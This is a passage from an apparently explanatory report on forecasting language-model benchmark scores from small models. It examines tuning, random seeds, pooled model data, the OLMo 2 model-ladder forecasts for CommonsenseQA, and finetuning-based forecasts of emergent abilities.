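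These experiments measured pretraining loss, not benchmark scores. But a badly tuned model with a higher loss will probably also score lower on benchmarks, which could make a predictable gain look unpredictable. For example, three well-tuned small models might score 30%, 35% and 40%, each with ten times the compute of the one before. A straight line fitted to these scores correctly predicts 45% for a target model with ten times more compute than the third. If bad tuning lowers the third score to 32%, the line predicts only 34%. The target model still scores 45%, 11 points above the forecast, and the chart shows a sudden improvement that would not appear if the third model were well tuned.

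A failed forecast based on one or two settings per size is therefore weak evidence of emergence. Thorough tuning is feasible at the smallest sizes. Lourie and colleagues estimate that a single run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million, if training text grows in proportion to model size.

They also found that lowering the learning rate towards the end of training reduced the squared error of the prediction on the test models by 98%. A checkpoint from halfway through a run has not had that final stage, so it tends to be worse than a finished model trained on the same amount of text. Plotting such checkpoints by tokens or compute therefore makes the small models look worse than they are. Plotting them by loss should distort the results less, because a checkpoint's position on the axis then reflects its higher loss.

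Even well-tuned small models support only limited extrapolation. When Lourie and colleagues repeated the fit with separate samples of 128 runs, the curves agreed near the scale of the small models but diverged at much larger scales, mainly because the samples gave very different estimates of the lowest loss any model could reach.

### Repeating the same training run

Well-tuned models of the same size can still differ because of the random seed, as Zhao and colleagues showed in experiments on counting and addition. For addition, they trained 200 networks at each size on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They made the networks larger by adding layers or widening each layer.

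Most runs either succeeded or failed, so the most common score jumped from low to high as the networks grew, while the average score and the share of successful runs rose more gradually. The main exception was the step from two layers to three, where success first became possible.

A developer who trains one model per size is likely to get a score close to the most common one, which can make a steady gain look like a sudden jump. In an invented example, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of training runs succeed at five increasing model sizes. A successful run scores 80% and a failed one scores zero, so the average score rises from 8% to 72% in equal steps of 16 points. But with one run per size, there is a 57% chance of seeing zeros up to some size and 80% at every size above it. Most of the other possible charts go up and down.

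The results still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous score, the loss on each sum's worst-predicted digit, which changes smoothly with the model's probabilities. The loss on MMLU questions also clustered in their experiment with partly reset Qwen2.5 models. When MMLU made up a tenth of the training mixture, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the results formed a single group (p < 0.001).

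The experiments are consistent with real thresholds. On the counting task, networks with one layer never handled the longer sequences, however wide they were, although they were almost perfect at the lengths used in training. In the addition experiment, successful runs appeared abruptly once the networks had three layers or a certain minimum width. Most runs still failed until the networks were larger than that, so a curve with one run per size would probably place the threshold too high.

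Random seeds can also make performance appear to decline with scale. On the counting task, the average score fell over a range of widths and then recovered. Successful runs kept improving with width, but fewer runs succeeded in the middle of the range.

When scores split like this, a forecaster has to predict both the chance of success and the score of a successful run. In the invented example, the average at the fourth size is 56%, but a developer who trains the target model once will get either 80% or zero. The distribution of scores may be predictable from smaller models even though the result of that one run is not, so a claim about emergence should specify which it concerns.

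It is unclear how often CommonsenseQA scores split this way. The low group in the Qwen2.5 experiment failed to learn the answer format, a problem the ranked format avoids. But Zhao and colleagues also found two groups in a grammar experiment that did not use multiple choice. Most six-layer networks learned the correct English rule for forming questions and scored 100%, while some followed a simpler, wrong rule and scored zero. Training the smallest models several times takes little compute and can reveal such groups before a curve is fitted.

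### Pooling models from many developers

A single model family rarely has more than a handful of sizes, so some researchers combine published models from many developers. This gives them far more data points and saves the cost of training, but the models differ in training text, design and post-training (further training to make a model follow instructions or reason better).

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected results for about 7,000 checkpoints from 2022 to 2026 on six benchmarks, not including CommonsenseQA. They estimated how well a good model can do after a given amount of pretraining compute. Their curve marks the score that 98% of post-trained models with that compute do not exceed:

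$$q(z) = y_0 + \frac{L}{1 + e^{-(a + \beta z)}}$$

where $z$ is the base-10 logarithm of compute and the other letters are fitted constants. The curve starts near $y_0$, rises in an S shape and levels off at $y_0 + L$. For 10²⁴ FLOPs, it gives 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54% on a set of difficult mathematics problems.

To check whether the curves last, the researchers fitted them to models from one period and tested them on models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics the curve kept moving upwards, which means that newer models did better with the same pretraining compute. A forecaster who used an old pooled curve for mathematics might mistake progress in training methods for an effect of scale.

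Zhang and colleagues deliberately avoided extrapolation, which the test for emergence requires, by comparing the periods only over the range of compute that both covered. Their result shows that the relation between compute and attainable scores was fairly stable over time on most of the benchmarks, but not that small models predicted larger ones. The curve also marks an upper limit for most models, so it does not predict the score of a particular target model.

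Among models without post-training, those with more pretraining compute often scored lower than models from other families with less. The upper limit for post-trained models rose much more consistently with compute. Pooled curves may therefore help a developer estimate what a compute budget could achieve, but this pattern makes it harder to use them to judge whether an ability came from pretraining at a larger scale.

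A large number of models can also make a forecast look more precise than it is. Many post-trained models start from the same base model and so have the same pretraining compute. A hundred versions of one base model show how much post-training can change its score, but they add only one value of pretraining compute to the fit. Five carefully matched models of different sizes may be more informative for forecasting CommonsenseQA scores.

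## Forecasting CommonsenseQA from small models, step by step

The Allen Institute for AI has trained a matched family of this kind for its OLMo 2 models. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses 16 small models, called a ladder, to forecast the scores of two much larger ones on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. For CommonsenseQA in the ranked format, the forecasts were 75.7% for the model with 7 billion parameters and 77.6% for the one with 13 billion. The models actually scored 72.6% and 74.1%.

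Both forecasts were about three points too high. Whether that error is small enough to call the gain predictable depends on how far the forecasts extrapolated and how accurate a cruder guess would have been.

### The ladder and its targets

The ladder has four model sizes, with about 190 million, 370 million, 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters, excluding the token embedding table. Bhagia and colleagues trained a separate model of each size at 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. Twenty is roughly the compute-optimal ratio, which gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute. The ratio has to vary because the fit has separate terms for model size and amount of training text.

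The target models are OLMo 2 7B, trained on about 4 trillion tokens, and OLMo 2 13B, trained on 5 trillion. Bhagia and colleagues tested both at the end of the first stage of pretraining, before the second stage that produces the finished models. The small models share the targets' design and mixture of training text. But the targets had about 570 and 380 tokens per parameter, so the forecast has to extend beyond the small models in this ratio as well as in size.

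The whole ladder took 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs, which is 3.2% of the compute for the 7B model, 1.3% of that for the 13B model and just under 1% of the two combined. The largest run in the ladder took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOPs, so the 7B and 13B targets took roughly 80 and 200 times as much compute, respectively.

The learning rate also decayed fully over each ladder model's own training length, as it did for the targets, so small and large models were compared at the end of complete training runs. For the other hyperparameters, Bhagia and colleagues scaled down the 7B model's settings instead of searching for the best ones at each size. Lourie and colleagues needed a lot of tuning at small sizes, so some of the ladder models might have performed better with separate tuning.

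### From model size and training text to task loss

Each prompt begins with five solved examples, and the model's answer is the option with the lowest loss per byte. Bhagia and colleagues measure task loss in bits, so their values are about 1.44 times those calculated with the natural logarithm.

They fitted the Chinchilla formula to task loss instead of pretraining loss, separately for each benchmark. Each of the 16 models supplies one data point, the average loss over its last five checkpoints. With $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens, the result for CommonsenseQA was

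$$L(N, D) = \frac{56.86}{N^{0.23}} + \frac{10.91}{D^{0.11}} + 0.00$$

For the 7B model, the first term is 0.31 and the second is 0.45, so the forecast loss is 0.76. The published constants are rounded, and with exponents this small, rounding noticeably changes the forecast. The unrounded fit must have given a loss nearer 0.71, because that value produces the published accuracy forecast in the next step.

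Loss is a better starting point than accuracy. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), which used CommonsenseQA and seven other benchmarks, found that accuracy on a single task varies considerably between checkpoints, especially in small models, while loss per byte generally gives smoother trends. On the ladder itself, the formula fitted the losses on all eight tasks with average errors between 0.2% and 1.2%.

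A close fit to the small models did not guarantee a good forecast. On CommonsenseQA, the forecast loss was 11.7% too low for the 7B model and 18.5% too low for the 13B model. Only one of the eight tasks had a larger error at 7B, and none did at 13B. Forecasting from training compute alone, instead of parameters and tokens, gave nearly the same errors, 12.5% and 18.8%.

The most suspicious part of the fit is its last term, $E$, which is zero. $E$ is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, and for the other seven tasks it is between 0.45 and 1.20. A value of zero would mean that a big enough model gives the correct answer a probability of 1 without seeing the options. But a question such as "Where can I stand on a river to see water falling without getting wet?" has several sensible answers, and even an ideal model would give some probability to "on the bank". The ladder models' losses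 on CommonsenseQA ran from about 1.6 down to 1.0 and were still falling, so they contained little information about where the loss would level off, and the fitted formula has it falling with no floor above zero.

### From task loss to accuracy

The second step converts task loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve. A weak model has a high loss and guesses, while a strong one has a low loss and answers nearly everything correctly. For CommonsenseQA, Bhagia and colleagues got

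$$\text{Accuracy}(L) = 1.00 - \frac{0.86}{1 + e^{-2.21\,(L - 1.13)}}$$

They had far more data for this step because intermediate checkpoints also have a task loss and an accuracy. They used about 1,400 checkpoints from the 16 runs, averaged neighbouring ones to reduce noise and left out the first tenth of each run. They also added an artificial point, an accuracy of 100% at a loss of zero, to keep noisy tasks from distorting the fit.

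A loss of 0.76 gives an accuracy of 73.7%, and a loss of 0.71 gives the published forecast of about 75.7%. At very high losses the curve levels off at 14%, below the 20% that random guessing would score. None of the ladder models was weak enough to correct this, since even the smallest answered about a third of the questions correctly, according to the fitted formulas. The forecasts do not depend on the high-loss end of the curve.

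### Why the loss forecast missed by more than the accuracy forecast

The accuracy forecasts were off by 4.2% and 4.7% of the observed scores, much less than the 11.7% and 18.5% by which the loss forecasts missed. The published errors and the fitted curve are enough to reconstruct what happened, give or take a few hundredths in the losses:

| | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast task loss | 0.71 | 0.66 |
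| Observed task loss | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Accuracy forecast from the forecast loss | 75.7% | 77.6% |
| Accuracy the curve gives for the observed loss | 71.9% | 71.7% |
| Observed accuracy | 72.6% | 74.1% |

The curve for CommonsenseQA is shallow. Near these values, a change of 0.01 in task loss moves accuracy by only about 0.4 points, so a loss forecast that was 0.09 too low added about 4 points to the 7B forecast. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most sensible continuation of a short description, the fitted curve is almost five times as steep at its steepest point, so the same error in loss could have shifted the accuracy forecast by 20 points.

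The two steps also erred in opposite directions, so some of the accuracy forecast's success on CommonsenseQA was luck. Given the 13B model's observed loss, the curve predicts 71.7% accuracy, which is 2.4 points too low. The error in the loss forecast added about 6 points, making the final forecast 3.5 points too high. A perfect loss forecast would therefore have reduced the final error only from 3.5 points to 2.4.

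In the table, the 13B model answered 1.5% more of the questions correctly than the 7B model, although its task loss was no lower. Chance could account for much of a gain that small. If the gain is real, the larger model may be better at rejecting wrong options, which task loss does not measure.

Comparing the percentages also makes the accuracy forecast look a little better than it was, because an observed score of 72.6% includes the 20 points expected from guessing. As a share of the points above chance, the misses are 5.9% and 6.5%.

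### Why a single step failed

Bhagia and colleagues also tried to predict accuracy directly from parameters and tokens, by putting the loss formula inside the S-shaped curve and fitting both together. The fit failed on CommonsenseQA. The fitted function did not depend on model size, so it would forecast the same score for models with 190 million and 13 billion parameters if both were trained on the same amount of text.

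The combined formula has seven free constants, which had to be fitted to only the final scores of the 16 ladder models. The 1,400 intermediate checkpoints no longer helped, because the formula skips the measured task loss that had made them useful. With so little data, the fit can make one term vanish and still match the small models tolerably well. The two-step method uses the 16 losses to fit the effects of model size and training text, and separately uses the checkpoints to fit the shape of the accuracy curve. Bhagia and colleagues report an average error of more than 30 points for the single-step forecasts across the eight tasks.

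That result comes from one formula fitted to 16 points, and direct forecasting still has supporters. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) proposes a law that predicts accuracy directly from training compute, and points out that errors from a badly chosen intermediate score carry over to the final forecast. The CommonsenseQA loss forecast had such an error, although the shallow curve limited its effect.

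### Judging a miss of three points

With 1,221 questions and an accuracy of about 73%, the standard error is 1.3 points, so the misses of 3.1 and 3.5 points are 2.4 and 2.8 standard errors. If a forecast exactly matched a model's underlying accuracy, the choice of questions would produce a miss of 3.1 points or more only about once in 66 tests. Even that overstates the role of chance, because the ladder models answered the same 1,221 questions, and the fit already reflects whether the set happens to be easy. The forecasts were probably too high for reasons other than chance.

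Though imperfect, the ladder forecast is much more accurate than simpler alternatives. The simplest is to assume that the target will score the same as the best small model. The largest ladder model scored about 64% on CommonsenseQA, so this baseline misses by about 9 points for the 7B model and 10 for the 13B model, around three times the ladder forecast's error. Fitting a straight line to the small models' accuracies against the logarithm of compute does no better. A rough calculation from the fitted formulas puts the line above 80% for the 7B model, because accuracy rose steeply with compute among the small models but had begun to level off by the scale of the targets.

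Comparing the forecasts with the baseline also shows that the ladder overstated the remaining gain by about a third, which is not apparent from the percentages. From the largest ladder model to the 7B target, accuracy rose by about 9 points, while the forecast was a rise of 12. For the 13B target, the rise was about 10 points and the forecast 14. The ladder did predict that accuracy would keep improving, but more slowly.

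### The other seven tasks

Bhagia and colleagues used the same procedure for every task. The errors below are in percentage points of accuracy. The last column gives the standard deviation of the largest ladder model's task loss over its final ten checkpoints.

| Task | Questions | Error, 7B | Error, 13B | Fluctuation in task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.0026 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.0019 |
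| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 0.0007 |
| Social IQa | 1,954 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.0024 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 0.0056 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 0.0047 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 0.0045 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 10.4 | 11.1 | 0.0037 |

The forecasts for four tasks were within about 2 points for both targets, and CommonsenseQA has the smallest errors of the remaining four. The largest errors are on ARC, a set of school science questions split into ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge. This is awkward because ARC-Challenge is the one task for which Meta had already used a similar two-step forecast, when developing Llama 3.

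The forecast was too low on both parts of ARC. Someone who had tested only ARC-Challenge would have seen a large model beat its forecast by 10 points and might have reported an emergent ability. But the miss came from the choice of intermediate score. When Bhagia and colleagues used the same small models but replaced task loss with the loss on C4, a collection of general web text, the ARC-Challenge errors fell to 0.9 and 2.5 points.

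They also tried another intermediate score, task cross-entropy, which compares the loss on the correct answer with the losses on the wrong ones. It gave the best predictions on CommonsenseQA, with errors of 1.9 and 2.0 points, compared with 4.2 and 5.2 for the C4 loss. On MMLU, its errors were 9 and 10 points. Task cross-entropy varies so little that a small error in predicting it can become a larger error in accuracy. On PIQA, which has two options per question, random guessing gives a task cross-entropy of 0.69, and a model with 83% accuracy has 0.65. For the 13B model, a 0.6% error in this score became a 2.9% error in accuracy, whereas the error in task loss on CommonsenseQA became a smaller error in accuracy.

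Choosing the best of the three intermediate scores for each task would bring the errors on seven of the eight tasks within 2.5 points for both targets, but the best score is known only in hindsight. Averaged over the eight tasks, C4 loss had smaller errors than task loss, at about 2 and 3.5 points for the two targets instead of 3.8 and 4.2. Bhagia and colleagues still recommend task loss as the general choice because it was more accurate on MMLU and HellaSwag, where the large number of questions makes the errors more trustworthy, and because they suspect that C4 may happen to resemble some of the benchmarks.

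### Fluctuation as a warning sign

To decide which forecasts to distrust before paying for the large model, Bhagia and colleagues propose looking at how much the largest ladder model fluctuates near the end of its training. In the table, the four tasks with the smallest fluctuations in task loss are also the four forecast to within about 2 points. CommonsenseQA fluctuated the most, so a developer using this check would have doubted its forecast in advance.

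The check works less well for ranking tasks by error. ARC-Challenge fluctuated less than CommonsenseQA, but its error was three times as large. Bhagia and colleagues report a correlation of 0.82 between the fluctuation in loss and the error of the second step for the 7B model, over these eight tasks and two others that they left out of the main results. Most of that correlation comes from Winogrande, one of the two omitted tasks, which had the largest fluctuation and by far the largest error. Without it, the correlation drops to about 0.33. The correlation between fluctuation and the error of the complete forecast is about as low, even over all ten tasks.

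Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) give firmer support in *Signal and Noise*, where they used the same ladder to forecast the 13B model on 30 tasks. Forecast errors tended to be larger on tasks where the 13B model's score fluctuated more over its last 30 checkpoints (a correlation of 0.65). The researchers also trained 20 models with a billion parameters, varying the random starting weights in half of them and the order of the training text in the other half. Scores that varied a lot between these models also fluctuated a lot near the end of a single run. A developer can therefore use a single run to roughly estimate how much luck affects a score.

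Heineman and colleagues treat the fluctuation in the target model's score as a lower limit on a forecast's expected error. If a model's score fluctuates by a point between its last checkpoints, a forecast that comes within a tenth of a point does so by luck. On CommonsenseQA, the accuracy of the largest ladder model fluctuated by about 0.35 points. If the target models' scores were similarly steady, fluctuation explains very little of a 3-point error.

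### The two tasks left out

Bhagia and colleagues took their eight tasks from the ten in *OLMES*, leaving out BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about a passage, and Winogrande, which asks what an ambiguous word in a sentence refers to. In the first version of the paper, from December 2024, they attributed this to non-monotonic scaling, meaning that results sometimes got worse as models grew. In the revised version of August 2025, they wrote that task loss and accuracy are noisier on these tasks.

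Leaving out the two tasks is reasonable for a developer who wants to know where the method is useful, but it raises the success rate. The method forecast four of the other eight tasks within about 2 points, which is 50%. Counting the two missing tasks as failures lowers the rate to 40%. That is close to the 39% of cases in which *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* found predictable scaling, though that study used different data and a different criterion.

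In the revised paper, the forecasts for the 7B model were off by 8.9% of the observed score on Winogrande but by only 1.8%, or less than 2 points, on BoolQ. Counting BoolQ as a success would bring the 7B model's success rate back to 50%. The success would be doubtful, because the loss forecast was off by 11.4% and the largest ladder model's accuracy fluctuated by 1.9 points between checkpoints.

### Social IQa, once on the emergent list

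Social IQa questions are about people's motives and reactions in everyday situations, and each has three answer options. Wei and colleagues included the BIG-Bench version in their 2022 list of emergent tasks. The ladder's Social IQa forecasts were within 1.2 points for the 7B model and 1.7 for the 13B model.

The two results are compatible because the tests used different models, prompts and methods. Wei and colleagues had a few widely spaced models from each of three older families, whereas Bhagia and colleagues had 16 closely related models, all trained more recently and on different text. BIG-Bench lists the options of a multiple-choice question in the prompt by default, whereas the ladder models saw five solved examples and no options. The 2022 classification relied on the shape of the accuracy curve, while the ladder forecast predicted accuracy from task loss and did not use the point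 where accuracy first rose above chance.

By the fitted formulas, the smallest ladder model, with 190 million parameters, scored about 42% on Social IQa. That is well above the 33% expected from guessing, so even this model had some of the ability. In this family and format, Social IQa therefore meets neither part of the 2022 definition of emergence, because the ability was present in the small models and the forecast predicted it. This result doesn't show whether the jump in the older models came from the prompt, the training text or the small number of model sizes. Settling that would require testing the ladder models with the BIG-Bench prompt.

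### Fixing the tolerance in advance

Bhagia and colleagues report forecast errors of 3.1 and 3.5 points on CommonsenseQA but set no pass mark, so readers have to choose one. Both forecasts fail with a tolerance of 2 points and pass with a tolerance of 5, so anyone who chooses between these tolerances after seeing the errors is also choosing whether the forecasts pass.

A forecaster can work out a sensible tolerance before the target model exists. Sampling error limits how small it can sensibly be. At the forecast accuracy of 75.7%, two standard errors on 1,221 questions come to 2.5 points, and a much tighter tolerance would reject some correct forecasts.

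The fitted curves add their own uncertainty. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses the same two-step method and estimates this uncertainty with a bootstrap, which refits a curve many times to random resamples of the data and records how much the results vary. This spread carries through to the final accuracy. A bootstrap cannot detect an error in the formula itself, such as a missing floor in the loss formula. The forecaster can partly guard against such errors by fitting both steps to the three smaller sizes, forecasting the models with 1.3 billion parameters, and checking how far off the results are. The real forecast extrapolates much further, so its tolerance should be at least as wide as the error in this test.

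The baseline limits how large the tolerance can be. The forecast for the 7B model was 12 points above the score of the largest ladder model, so a tolerance of 12 points would have accepted a target that had not improved at all. A tolerance of half the forecast gain, 6 points, would still require a substantial improvement. CommonsenseQA passes for both targets with a 6-point tolerance but fails for both if the tolerance covers only the 2.5 points of sampling error.

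The error tolerance also has to depend on how far the forecast extrapolates. When Bhagia and colleagues cut the ladder back to 0.1% of the 7B model's training compute, the error on MMLU rose from 1.3% to about 12%. Adding larger models to the ladder generally helped more than training the small ones for longer. They also used the full ladder to forecast OLMo 2 32B, which took about three times as much compute as the 13B model. The errors were larger overall, but those on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa stayed within 3 points.

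### What "CommonsenseQA is predictable" means here

In this test, 16 OLMo 2 models of up to 1.3 billion parameters were enough to forecast the CommonsenseQA accuracy of models in the same family with 80 to 200 times as much compute as the largest of the 16. The test used five solved examples and the ranked format. The forecasts were 3 to 4 points too high, but their error was about a third of the error from assuming no further gain. If an error of that size is acceptable, the gain was predictable under these conditions and therefore not emergent in the 2022 sense.

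The claim covers only average accuracy, not task loss or the answers to individual questions. The forecast's precision is weak evidence for it, because two errors partly cancelled. The strongest evidence is that every model in the ladder already scored well above 20%, so there was a trend to extend, and the targets scored not far below that trend. In the lettered format, small models like these tend to answer at random, and the same ladder shows no such trend.

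## Forecasting when every small model scores at chance

The model ladder could forecast accuracy on CommonsenseQA because even its smallest model did better than guessing. When every small model scores about 20%, the score expected from guessing, there is no trend in accuracy to extend, so a forecaster needs other evidence that larger models will do better.

To forecast from small models that score at chance, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, finetuned the models, or trained them further on examples of the task. A finetuned model starts to beat chance at a smaller scale than a model that only sees a few solved examples in its prompt. The researchers measured how that scale changes with the amount of finetuning and used the trend to forecast the scale at which models would succeed from the prompt alone.

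### Four benchmarks with flat curves

Snell and colleagues studied OpenLLaMA, a family of open models from 2023 with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They used four benchmarks: CommonsenseQA, MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics word problems) and CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical). The 3-billion-parameter model stayed at or near chance on all four, even after a trillion training tokens, while the two larger models rose above chance before the end of their training. GSM8K was borderline because three of the small model's checkpoints were slightly past the point where accuracy starts to rise. Those checkpoints still scored under 3%, compared with 2.6% for always giving the most common answer in the training questions.

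The researchers fitted each forecast only to 3-billion-parameter checkpoints and tested it on the larger models. They measured scale by pretraining loss. On each benchmark, performance at all three sizes followed roughly the same curve when plotted against loss, with or without finetuning. They could therefore use checkpoints from one training run instead of training separate small models.

### How finetuning moves the elbow

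The method describes each scaling curve as a flat line that turns upwards:

$$\text{Score} = A \cdot \max(E - L,\ 0) + B$$

Here $L$ is the model's pretraining loss and $B$ is the score at the flat part of the curve. $E$ is the elbow, the loss at which scores start to rise, and $A$ is the steepness of the rise. Real scores level off eventually, but Snell and colleagues wanted only to locate the elbow. Their method therefore forecasts when models will start to beat chance, not what a particular large model will score.

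For CommonsenseQA, they took nine checkpoints of the small model, from 10 billion to a trillion training tokens. They finetuned each one on the full set of training questions and on random subsets, from half of the questions down to a thirty-second, with two different samples at each size. That makes 17 training sets and 153 finetuned models. The more questions they used, the higher the loss at which models began to beat chance. They described the shift with

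$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

where $D$ is the number of finetuning examples and $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ are fitted constants. To forecast the elbow for a model that only gets a prompt, they set $D$ to the number of solved examples in the prompt, which is seven for CommonsenseQA.

For example, with natural logarithms and the invented constants $k$ = 0.01, $\alpha$ = 2 and $C$ = 1.80, the elbow is at a loss of 2.64 after finetuning on 9,700 questions, 2.30 after 1,200 and 2.13 after 300. A small model with a loss of 2.0 is past all three elbows, so finetuning on any of these sets lifts it above chance. With $D$ = 7, the elbow is at 1.84, so the same model still guesses when only prompted. The forecast is that prompted models will start to improve once their loss falls to 1.84.

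The fit covers a 32-fold range of $D$, down to about 300 questions in the smallest CommonsenseQA subset, and the forecast extrapolates down by a further factor of about 40, to the seven examples in a prompt. The method treats these as finetuning examples, although prompting doesn't change the model's weights. That assumption seems to matter little, since setting $D$ anywhere from one to ten times the number of prompt examples barely changed the accuracy of the forecasts.

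### How close the forecasts came

Snell and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 nats of the elbow they found after adding the larger models' results. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural.) All four forecasts passed:

| Benchmark | Forecast elbow | Observed elbow | 90% range of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 1.781 to 1.843 |
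| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 1.813 to 2.003 |
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 1.825 to 1.869 |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 1.712 to 1.804 |

CommonsenseQA has the smallest error, at 0.003 nats. But a tolerance of 0.1 nats is generous. In Meta's LLaMA 2 family, whose models were all trained on the same amount of text, the loss falls by 0.1 nats between 13 and 34 billion parameters. A forecast could therefore misjudge the necessary model size by more than a factor of two and still pass.

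The four observed elbows are also close together, which makes passing the test four times less impressive than it sounds. Guessing 1.90 for every benchmark would have come within 0.1 nats of all four, with an average error of 0.08. However, nobody could have known in advance to choose 1.90, and the actual forecasts had a smaller average error, 0.03.

The uncertainty ranges look too narrow. The observed elbow should fall outside a 90% range about one time in ten, but it did on two of the four benchmarks, MMLU and CoLA. Four cases are too few to be sure, but a developer who relied on these ranges would probably have been overconfident.

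### How much warning the method gives

A forecast made just before an ability appears is of little use, so Snell and colleagues repeated the fit without the most advanced checkpoints. For each benchmark, they found the least advanced set of checkpoints that still gave a successful forecast. On MMLU, the earliest model past the elbow used 4.3 times as much compute as the best checkpoint in that set. The ratio was 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for CoLA and only 1.9 for CommonsenseQA.

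The GSM8K figure is less reliable than it looks. The forecast succeeded without the last two checkpoints, narrowly failed without the last three, and succeeded again without the last four. The researchers attribute the failure to noise and count the earliest success. Stopping at the first failure instead would shrink the warning to about 1.3 times the compute.

For CommonsenseQA, the forecast depends on the most advanced checkpoint, which was trained on a trillion tokens. The forecast still succeeds without the three earliest checkpoints, but without the most advanced one the error rises from 0.003 to 0.985 nats. That is about four times the difference in loss between the 7- and 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 models, so the forecast is useless. The choice of finetuning questions matters as much. With two random samples of questions at each size, one set of samples gives an error of 0.035 nats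 and the other gives 1.557.

Snell and colleagues reran the CommonsenseQA fit 18 times, each time leaving out some of the checkpoints or finetuning sets, and ten of the reruns missed by more than 0.1 nats. For GSM8K, only two of 18 did. Some misses are expected with less data, but ten is enough that the near-perfect forecast from the full data looks partly lucky.

Snell and colleagues' method predicts only two to four times ahead in training compute. The largest GPT-3 model had 13.6 times the compute of the next largest, so the method would not have predicted its performance from the smaller models. They contrast their result with OpenAI's work on GPT-4, which forecast an ability from models with a thousandth of the compute. OpenAI's small models, however, had already started to improve on the task.

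### An untested forecast for coding

The researchers also tried the method on APPS, a benchmark of difficult programming problems, using LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Even the largest solved only 0.16% of the problems when given two solved examples in the prompt, and the two smaller models solved 0.04%. Finetuning again moved the elbow towards weaker models, which suggests that the effect extends to difficult benchmarks.

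The forecast elbow was about 0.15 nats below the loss of the 70-billion-parameter model. To convert the elbow's loss into a model size, Snell and colleagues fitted a scaling law to the losses of four LLaMA 2 models, which they read off a published chart. The fit gave about 325 billion parameters, with a range of roughly 250 to 500 billion. A bootstrap estimate of the uncertainty widened the range to 225 to 830 billion.

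They could not check the forecast because it is for a LLaMA 2 model trained on the same text but larger than Meta's largest, which had 70 billion parameters. Later models that solve such problems don't test the forecast either, because they differ in training text and methods as well as size.

A further experiment suggests that the training text might matter. OpenLLaMA has a second version, trained on a different mixture of text that includes more code. On MMLU, the method predicted from small models that the second version would start to improve at a higher loss than the first, and it did. Berti and colleagues take this as evidence that better training text makes abilities appear earlier. However, the second version also cuts text into tokens differently, and the losses at which the two versions actually started to improve differ by only 4%. If the researchers measured loss per token, a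 small difference in average token length could account for that gap.

### Why CommonsenseQA gets two verdicts

In the ladder test, CommonsenseQA was predictable and not emergent. In the OpenLLaMA test it fits the 2022 description of an emergent ability, with scores at chance in the small model and well above it in larger ones. The two set-ups differ in several ways:

| | Model ladder | OpenLLaMA test |
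|---|---|---|
| Small models | 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
| Their CommonsenseQA scores | about 34% to 64% | about 20% |
| Solved examples in the prompt | 5 | 7 |
| Answer format | ranked | very probably lettered |
| What the researchers forecast | accuracy of two larger models | loss at which accuracy starts to rise |

Scale cannot explain the difference. The fully trained OpenLLaMA model had about 4,000 times the training compute of the weakest ladder model, yet it scored at chance while the ladder model got a third of the questions right. It is also hard to believe that different training text could make up for so large a gap in training compute, or that two more examples in the prompt could reduce a capable model's score to chance.

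The answer format can explain why the small models score at chance. Snell and colleagues took their CommonsenseQA prompt from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), then removed the written-out reasoning from its solved examples, leaving only the final answers. Their description of the experiment doesn't specify how the prompt presents the options, but the scores strongly suggest the lettered format. If the model had ranked the answer texts, a 3-billion-parameter model should have scored far above the 20% expected by chance.

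This is why Bhagia and colleagues chose the ranked format for the ladder. They note that it tracks progress across a wide range of model sizes, whereas the ability to answer by letter "does not emerge until the model has several billion parameters". Likewise, the OpenLLaMA model with 3 billion parameters scored at chance, while those with 7 and 13 billion succeeded.

Removing the reasoning from the prompt is a less likely cause. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* reports that written-out reasoning can turn a flat scaling curve into a steep one on some tasks, but it brought Google's PaLM only a minimal gain on CommonsenseQA. Larger models in that paper also did better on CommonsenseQA with ordinary prompts, so scores on that benchmark can rise with scale without written-out reasoning.

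Snell and colleagues also tested the 2023 argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that a continuous score would remove the jump. They plotted the log-probability of the correct answer on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, and both benchmarks still showed emergence. This is good evidence that a continuous score does not always smooth out a jump. It is weaker evidence that everyday knowledge appears suddenly, because the probability of the correct letter also stays flat in models that cannot yet answer by letter.

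So the two tests probably measure different abilities. The ladder test measures whether a model assigns a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong ones, which improves gradually from very small models upwards. The OpenLLaMA test also requires the model to pick the matching letter, which small models cannot do. Scoring the same OpenLLaMA checkpoints in both formats could settle the matter. If scores rose steadily when the answers were ranked by probability but stayed at 20% when the model had to pick a letter, the format would be the cause.

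### What finetuning might be adding

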